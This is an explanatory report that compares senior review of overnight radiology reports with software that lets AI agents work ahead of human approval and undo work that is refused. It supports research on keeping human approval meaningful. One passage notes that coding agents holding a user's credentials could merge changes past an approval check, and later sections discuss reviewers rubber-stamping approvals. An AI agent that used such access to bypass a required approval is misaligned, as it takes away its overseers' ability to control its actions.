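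Blinded evidence also suggests that trainees do well. Howlett, Drinkwater and colleagues (2017), in *The accuracy of interpretation of emergency abdominal CT in adult patients*, reported a UK audit of 4,931 patients. They told a senior radiologist at each hospital to read the scan before looking at any earlier report.

| Author of the report | Reports | Major disagreement with the auditor |
|---|---|---|
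| Trainee | 1,769 | 4.6% |
| Senior at the hospital | 2,734 | 3.1% |
| Senior working off site | 391 | 8.7% |
| Senior adding a later review | 1,256 | 2.9% |

Trainees did almost as well as seniors at the same hospital. The figures are uncertain because the auditors may have known what surgeons later found, and only 58% of the invited departments took part. Still, they make it hard to argue that low rates come only from deference. At Nottingham, seniors who could see the trainee's report made changes that might have affected treatment in the reports on 8.3% of body scans, compared with the blinded auditors' 4.6%. The two sets of scans were different, but those seniors do not seem to have been especially deferential.

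The largest comparison comes from breast screening in England, where two experts read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for more tests. At some centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, and at others the software hid it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,119,191 women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the first decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. Seeing the first decision may therefore have produced about six extra agreements per 100 such cases.

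Part of the gap may come from differences between centres, since first readers, who had no second opinion to see in either case, also recalled slightly fewer women where the second reader was blinded. Blinding made no clear difference to the number of cancers found, but 22.1% of the women recalled under blinding had cancer, compared with 20.6% of those recalled without it.

Seeing that the first reader had decided *not* to recall a woman made almost no difference to the second reader's decision. Among women attending their first screening, second readers chose recall in about 2.3% of these cases, whether or not they could see the first decision. This is mildly reassuring for overnight scans, where the usual mistake is to miss something. But a trainee's written report may be more persuasive than a recorded "no recall", especially if it offers a convincing explanation for the patient's pain.

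### Planted errors

Blinded studies show how often two readers differ, but usually not which one is right. Researchers can solve that problem by planting errors, as Anthropic did in its test of permission prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

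| Radiologists | Correct ratings, correct suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are far larger than the six percentage points in breast screening, but the two results are compatible. The screening figure is an average over all recalls, including many in which the first reader was right and blinding could make little difference, while Dratsch's right-hand column covers only cases in which the first opinion was wrong. If most trainees' reports are correct, a senior could accept many of the wrong ones while agreeing only slightly more often overall than a blinded reader would.

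The experiment may overstate how much suggestions sway radiologists, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the left-hand column. Radiologists may also trust a new AI product more than a trainee. However, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had.

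A radiologist who already expects a particular answer can look at the scan again and still get it wrong. In *Seeing isn't necessarily believing*, 21 radiologists wore eye trackers while they read X-rays, some of which came with misleading patient histories. The misleading histories cut accuracy by about 40%. In most of the misdiagnoses, the radiologist had looked at the abnormality for more than a second.

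However, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes a small pilot in which radiologists worked from simulated AI drafts containing errors, with no apparent loss of accuracy. It recommends a larger trial before anyone relies on the result. A hospital could test its own morning review by adding errors to a few preliminary reports after the patient's doctors have received the real findings.

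### Senior cover through the night

Some hospitals now avoid the delay by having a senior radiologist issue final reports overnight. Radiology Business describes one such change, after which emergency reports took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2. Trainees still cover part of the night alone in many places. The review *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites surveys in which they did so at 38% to 43% of institutions.

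Direct supervision appears to greatly reduce disagreement. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2016), seniors disagreed with 0.5% of CT readings by supervised trainees and 2.4% by trainees working alone. For MRI, the figures were 1.1% and 3.7%. But the rates for trainees working alone are identical to Weinberg and colleagues', so RSNA seems to be comparing different hospitals, which may have graded disagreements differently.

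At San Francisco's public hospital, which UCSF staffs, disagreements fell 55% after seniors began giving final reports until midnight, according to UCSF's *New Clinical Program*. Some of that fall was automatic, because when a senior writes the only report, there is no earlier one to disagree with, even if the senior is wrong.

For the same reason, *Overnight resident versus 24-hour attending radiologist coverage* (2018) argues that having a senior radiologist on duty overnight could make patients less safe. Hospitals that do this generally stop having a second radiologist, who specializes in that part of the body, check every scan. The senior on duty may have a different specialty. *Preliminary Reports in the Emergency Department* examined 65,780 reports and found that seniors reading outside their specialty made mistakes about as often as trainees.

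Suppose a trainee and a senior outside their specialty would each make 50 mistakes in 1,000 scans, so patients face the same number of mistakes overnight. If a specialist checks the trainee's reports in the morning and catches 40 of the mistakes, ten remain by lunchtime, whereas all 50 remain if the senior's reports are final. If the night senior is the right specialist and makes only 20 mistakes, 30 fewer patients have a wrong report overnight than with the trainee, but ten more still have one at lunchtime. The better choice then depends on how much of the overnight harm doctors can undo. A hospital that can afford both could have a senior on duty at night and a specialist review in the morning.

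### Rereading, grading and telephoning

The strongest evidence supports reading the scan again instead of only checking the report. *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams* (Crone, VanZant and colleagues, 2025) covers 301 scans of injured patients transferred to a specialist centre. The second reading changed treatment for 25 of 135 patients, and seven needed surgery or another procedure because of it. The paper cites earlier analyses in which the second reading was more accurate about 90% of the time.

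Those second readers could see the first report, so rereading can help even without blinding. The reference site Radiopaedia advises radiologists to form their own view before opening earlier reports. The breast screening results give this advice some support, though the measured benefit is modest. Following it should take little extra time, since the radiologist has to look at the scan anyway.

Some evidence also supports grading disagreements. In *The Clinical Impact of Resident-attending Discrepancies*, the grade the senior gave at the time matched how much the patient's care later changed. But counting disagreements is a poor way to compare trainees, because the count depends so much on who checked the work. It may be more useful for comparing seniors. If one senior agrees with 88% of reports and another with 99%, the hospital could have a third radiologist reread a sample of each senior's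 scans without seeing the trainee's or the senior's report.

A correction is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In Seoul, the senior phones a liaison doctor about any critical disagreement, and the software texts the doctors on call. None of these studies tested whether phoning gives better results than leaving a corrected report in the patient's file, although the need to call is fairly obvious when the patient has gone home. Diagnostic Imaging reports on 502 patients discharged before a senior found the disagreement. Staff lost track of 8% of those with less urgent findings. In San Francisco, about 16% of the hospital's patients have no stable housing, which makes them harder to reach.

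The timing of a review can matter as much as its content. In the UK audit, the senior's later review was available before the operation for 356 of the 554 surgical patients with a recorded answer. For the other 198, it came too late to inform the decision to operate.

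## Software that lets agents work ahead and undo the result

An agent's work is often easier to undo than surgery that began on a mistaken overnight report, because much of the work exists only as files in a workspace. In *speculative execution*, software acts on a guess about something not yet known and holds back any lasting effects. It keeps the work if the guess was right, and otherwise discards it and continues from where it was before. Computer processors use this method to avoid waiting for slow operations, and researchers are adapting it to AI agents.

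An agent that works ahead of an approval assumes the person will say yes. Most of the new systems predict something else, such as the rest of a user's request or the agent's own next step, and can check the prediction within seconds or minutes. Their methods for holding back and discarding work could still be useful to an agent that is waiting for a person.

### Starting before the user has finished speaking

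*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants built to start work while the user is still talking. For example, a user might say, "Send Sam the agenda for Friday. No, wait, send it to Priya."

1. The words reach the agent a few at a time. After the first sentence, it plans three *tool calls* (requests to use a piece of software): look up Sam's address, find the agenda and send the email. Each call has a number.
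2. The two lookups only read information, so they run immediately. Sending an email has a lasting effect, so the software holds that call back. The researchers sorted the tools into these two groups by hand.
3. The user changes their mind, and the agent cancels the lookup of Sam's address.
4. The software then also cancels the email, because it needed that address. If the lookup has already finished but the agent hasn't read the result, the software discards the result and tells the agent not to expect it. The search for the agenda continues.
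5. The agent looks up Priya's address and plans a new email.
6. The commit point comes when the user has finished speaking and the agent has stopped revising its plan. The software assumes the agent has stopped when it pauses or issues a call with a new, higher number. The email to Priya can then go out.

The user only stops talking and never approves the email, so the agent could still send Priya the wrong agenda. An approval system would have to hold the email until somebody had reviewed and approved it.

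### Running changes in a copy

Even running tests can create or alter files, so a coding agent that held back every change could do little ahead of time. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead runs likely future actions in *forks*, separate copies of the agent's workspace. Each fork records its action and the version of the workspace it started from.

When the agent chooses its next action, the software looks for a fork that already ran that exact action from the current version of the files. If it finds one, it keeps the result, including any changed files. Otherwise, it runs the action normally. Whenever the agent's real work changes the files, the software discards every fork that started from the old version. Forks copy only files, so an action with effects that the software can't isolate, such as sending a message to another company, can't run until the agent chooses it.

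The software predicted the right action only 11.0% of the time with one guess and 23.7% with 32. Starting actions early still saves time because 17% of tool calls take up 97% of the time that agents spend on tools.

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks dependence more finely by recording which files each early action reads. A change to the checkout therefore doesn't invalidate an early test that didn't read any of its files. The software kept 42% of its guesses, and the researchers estimate that it needs to keep about 20% to break even. In an audit of 4,010 decisions, it never kept an early result that it should have rejected. It also detected all 20 hidden dependencies the researchers planted.

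The table converts the published speeds into time saved or lost.

| System and test | Time taken | Accuracy or tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative Interaction Agents, cloud model | 20% to 42% less | 0.6 to 1.7 points lower |
| Speculative Interaction Agents, small models | 39% to 56% less | 1.1 to 3.5 points lower |
| Speculative Interaction Agents, small models with natural speech | 54% to 66% more | 3.9 to 8.4 points lower |
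| AOSpec | 12% to 33% less | Unchanged by design |
| TomasuLLM | 21% to 26% less | No difference found |

AOSpec's figures come from replaying recorded runs, not from live agents. Its savings were largest with the fastest models. Both AOSpec and TomasuLLM need extra computing power for guesses they throw away.

The natural speech test used 177 recorded requests, in which people hesitated, corrected themselves and changed their minds. The small models often got stuck repeating actions. Ordinary agents also did badly, getting only about one in five requests right, and the timings come from just ten requests. But a change of mind is the closest thing in the study to a refusal, and the method did worst on the requests that included changes of mind.

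A guess that somebody will say yes is much more likely to be right than a guess about an agent's next action. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts and 61% of plans. The risk grows when an agent builds one guess on another, because a single no can invalidate everything after it. If the answers were independent, an agent that assumed five approvals would keep all its work 86% of the time for permission prompts, but only 8% of the time for plans. Chen, Guo and colleagues found a similar decline for predicted actions, with existing methods getting the next one right 20.9% of the time but all of the next five only 1.2% of the time.

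The two coding systems also avoid work that would be a serious loss if a late refusal forced them to discard it. TomasuLLM never runs a guessed edit early, because the content of an edit depends on what the agent has read. It mostly discards tests and file reads, which matter little. By contrast, if a human rejected a database design after three hours, an agent that had kept working would have to discard the checkout feature it had built on that design.

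### An approval for one exact version

A late approval can also end up covering something the reviewer never saw. In the online shop, the developer might approve the tables at two o'clock, the agent might alter them at three, and the software might merge them at four. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a check that would stop this. Their design stores each approval in a log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. A separate program holds the only key to the final action, such as merging or publishing, and compares the approval with four things before it acts:

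- **The exact change.** The approval includes a *hash*, a short code calculated from the content. If anyone edits the content afterwards, the hash no longer matches.
- **The evidence shown.** The log keeps a copy of what the reviewer saw, such as test results. The software can reuse an old approval only if the new evidence matches.
- **The policy version.** The reviewer must have decided under the version of the organisation's rules that the software fixed when the task began.
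- **The steps executed.** The agent must have passed through the approval step required for the route it actually took. An approval on another route doesn't count.

If any of these checks fails, the program blocks the action. The agent's edit at three o'clock would change the hash, so the two o'clock approval would lapse and the tables would need another review.

The check works only if the agent can't bypass it. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically have access to the user's credentials when they run commands. An agent could use those credentials to merge the tables without the check.

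An approved action can also do something the reviewer didn't expect. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes software that compares an action's actual changes with the approved ones and lets work continue only if they match. In tests, it rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and planted fault. This check is especially useful when approval is deferred, because it catches an error before the agent builds on it.

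The tests of Guarded Commits mainly show that its record-keeping works. The researchers generated 999 plans, some with an approval step that was missing, of the wrong kind or present on only some routes. The software accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. They also converted 271,035 recorded decisions about agents' pull requests, machine translations and writing suggestions into the new format. The original content was available for 252,386 of these decisions, and its hash matched in every case.

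Reusing old approvals would have replaced only 0.9% of code reviews. It would have replaced 72.0% of reviews of writing suggestions, but in about 38% of those cases the person had decided differently. Either the software's matching missed something that mattered to people, or people decided inconsistently. A rule that skipped review of short, apparently low-risk translations did worse: its result differed from the person's recorded decision in about 63% of the cases it added. The researchers did not try the system in a live workflow or compare it with existing approval tools.

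Strict matching can also create a lot of extra reviewing, as it did when Chromium began cancelling approvals whenever an author added or removed a file. If an agent revises its work all afternoon, reviewers may not reread the tables the fifth time they see them. The check applies only to the final action, so it doesn't stop the agent from building on an unapproved design, and neither do the merge rules for stacked pull requests.

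### One refusal, step by step

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treat a whole task as one *transaction*, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Cordon makes local changes in a separate copy and puts outgoing messages in an outbox. Suppose the shop's agent works this way, with a test copy of the database:

1. At 1 p.m., the agent drafts tables that allow one address per customer, and asks the developer to approve them. The live database stays the same.
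2. By 3 p.m., it has written the checkout and the delivery pages in the same copy.
3. It writes an email asking customers to confirm their one delivery address. The email goes into the outbox.
4. The delivery manager sees a preview of the new pages and signs a contract with a courier that accepts one address per customer.
5. At 4 p.m., the developer refuses the tables. Cordon discards the copy and empties the outbox.

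| What existed at 4 p.m. | After the refusal |
|---|---|
| Draft tables | Gone, and the live database never changed |
| Checkout and delivery pages | Gone |
| Email to customers | Never sent |
| Record of the task | Kept for later inspection |
| Agent's notes | Kept if the software stores them outside the copy |
| Courier contract | Still in force |

In tests on five fixed scenarios, Cordon restored the earlier state in a median of about four milliseconds, and the agent resumed correctly in all 15 checks.

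Holding back emails also seems to work. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar outbox, which sent all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. Atomix reports to the agent that a message is queued, so the agent can continue. But if the shop's agent needs customers' replies before it can write the next page, the approval becomes a blocking one for that page.

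The agent's notes need more care, because a refusal makes some of them false, such as "the checkout is finished", and leaves others true, such as "customers send gifts to other addresses". *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores the agent's surroundings after a failure but keeps some of what the agent learned. It saves the goal, facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and the reason the last one failed. It leaves out claims about the current state, which rollback may have made false.

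On a set of simulated science tasks, agents using the model DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 76.8% of the time with both rollback and notes, 69.4% with rollback alone, and 70.5% with notes alone. In these tests, a language model decided when to roll back and diagnosed what had gone wrong. But if a developer clicks "reject" without giving a reason, the agent has to guess what was wrong and may draft the same tables again.

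The courier contract is the hardest to deal with, because Cordon has no record of it. Cordon can trace which of the agent's steps depended on the draft, but not what a colleague decided after looking at it. The developer may not know that the delivery manager saw the preview.

### Making a refusal discard less

When a reviewer rejects a step, how much later work is lost depends partly on how closely the software tracks which steps depend on it. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a strong model that reviews several steps drafted by a weaker one. The strong model keeps the steps before the first bad one and discards the rest, because later steps may rest on the mistake. If the shop's agent wrote the help pages after the tables and the tables were rejected, this rule would discard the help pages too, even though they don't use the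 tables. Tracking which files each step read, as TomasuLLM does, could save them.

An agent could also prepare for both answers. Atomix can run alternatives as separate transactions, keep the one somebody chooses and discard the others. The shop's agent could build one version with a single address and another with several. If somebody refused the single address, the shop could switch to pages that already exist, though people would still have to check them. Building both versions takes about twice as much computing, and the number of versions doubles with each further yes-or-no question, so five open questions would need 32. The approach also works only if the agent foresees the objection, and an agent that never thought of gifts would not build the second version.

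Rollback by itself gives the developer a little more time to refuse the flawed tables. In the earlier example, each dependent piece adds 2 units to the work that refusal would require. If half a unit of that is clean-up, instant rollback removes it, and refusal stays sensible for three hours instead of two and a quarter. The other 1.5 units are writing, testing and reading the new pages, which rollback doesn't speed up.

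### Effects the software can't take back

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for letting agents act first and having people check the results. They argued that a result is often easier to judge than the code that would produce it. They accepted that for some work, such as an audit report, people may need to check how it was done. They also warned that when feedback is late, more work may depend on a mistake.

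The system uses undo when possible and *damage confinement* otherwise. For example, nobody can unsend an email after a certain time, so a user might let an agent read emails but not send them. This limits the harm from a mistake without making the agent wait for approval, but the agent can't finish any task that involves sending an email.

GoEX offers two ways to undo a database change, but both have drawbacks when the user takes hours to decide whether to keep it. It can leave the change unfinished until then, which guarantees a clean reversal but may make other users, such as a shop's customers, wait. It can also make the change immediately and reverse it later with a command written by a language model. This lets other people keep working, but the command may not restore everything. Testing the change on a separate copy of the database avoids both problems, but the shop's customers keep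 ordering in the meantime, so the developer would be approving a design tested on old data.

Even actions that can be undone may have lasting effects. Atomix gives the example of a travel agent that books a hotel immediately and cancels if the flight falls through. The hotel may charge a fee, and it may already have turned away another guest. Atomix acknowledges that people outside the system can see such an action before the software reverses it.

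All of these systems also depend on correct labels for each tool. If a tool marked "reversible" also notifies customers, the software will still let it run early. For *Can You Undo It?* (2026), one author rated 148 tools by how reversible their effects were and agreed with the draft ratings for only 75. For most of the tools, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches, so even his ratings are a weak standard. The business system that Pan and Hou describe supplements fixed labels by raising the risk level of any request that has no undo or affects more than ten items.

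Many agents have no such protection. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any form of rollback.

### Whether reviewers would use the undo button

The tests of Speculative Interaction Agents, AOSpec, TomasuLLM, Cordon, Atomix and Guarded Commits measured the software's speed and accuracy, but not whether people are willing to refuse finished work. Cordon's main timings also leave out the time spent waiting for approval. GoEX argues that results are easier to check, but doesn't test this with reviewers.

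Two other studies did involve people. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions to approve or deny actions that an agent had proposed but not yet carried out. The researchers varied how much the screen showed about earlier steps and their combined consequences. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), participants looked for mistakes in runs that an agent had completed. In one run, the agent had read a list of existing customer reviews but didn't use it to exclude old reviews when updating a spreadsheet. The study tested whether people notice a mistake, but not whether they would discard the work because of it.

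Seeing finished work could help a reviewer notice flaws, but it could also make them more reluctant to reject it. A developer who tries to send a gift through the shop's checkout might discover that there is nowhere to enter a second address, which is easy to miss in a list of tables. However, the checkout would already work for most customers, and people tend to favour finishing what is nearly complete, a preference that a four-millisecond undo doesn't remove.

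Researchers could separate the two effects by giving all reviewers the same flawed tables, pointing out the flaw, and promising that the agent will rebuild anything they reject within minutes. Half the reviewers would also see the finished checkout. If that half rejected the tables less often than the others, the burden of rework would be an unlikely explanation.
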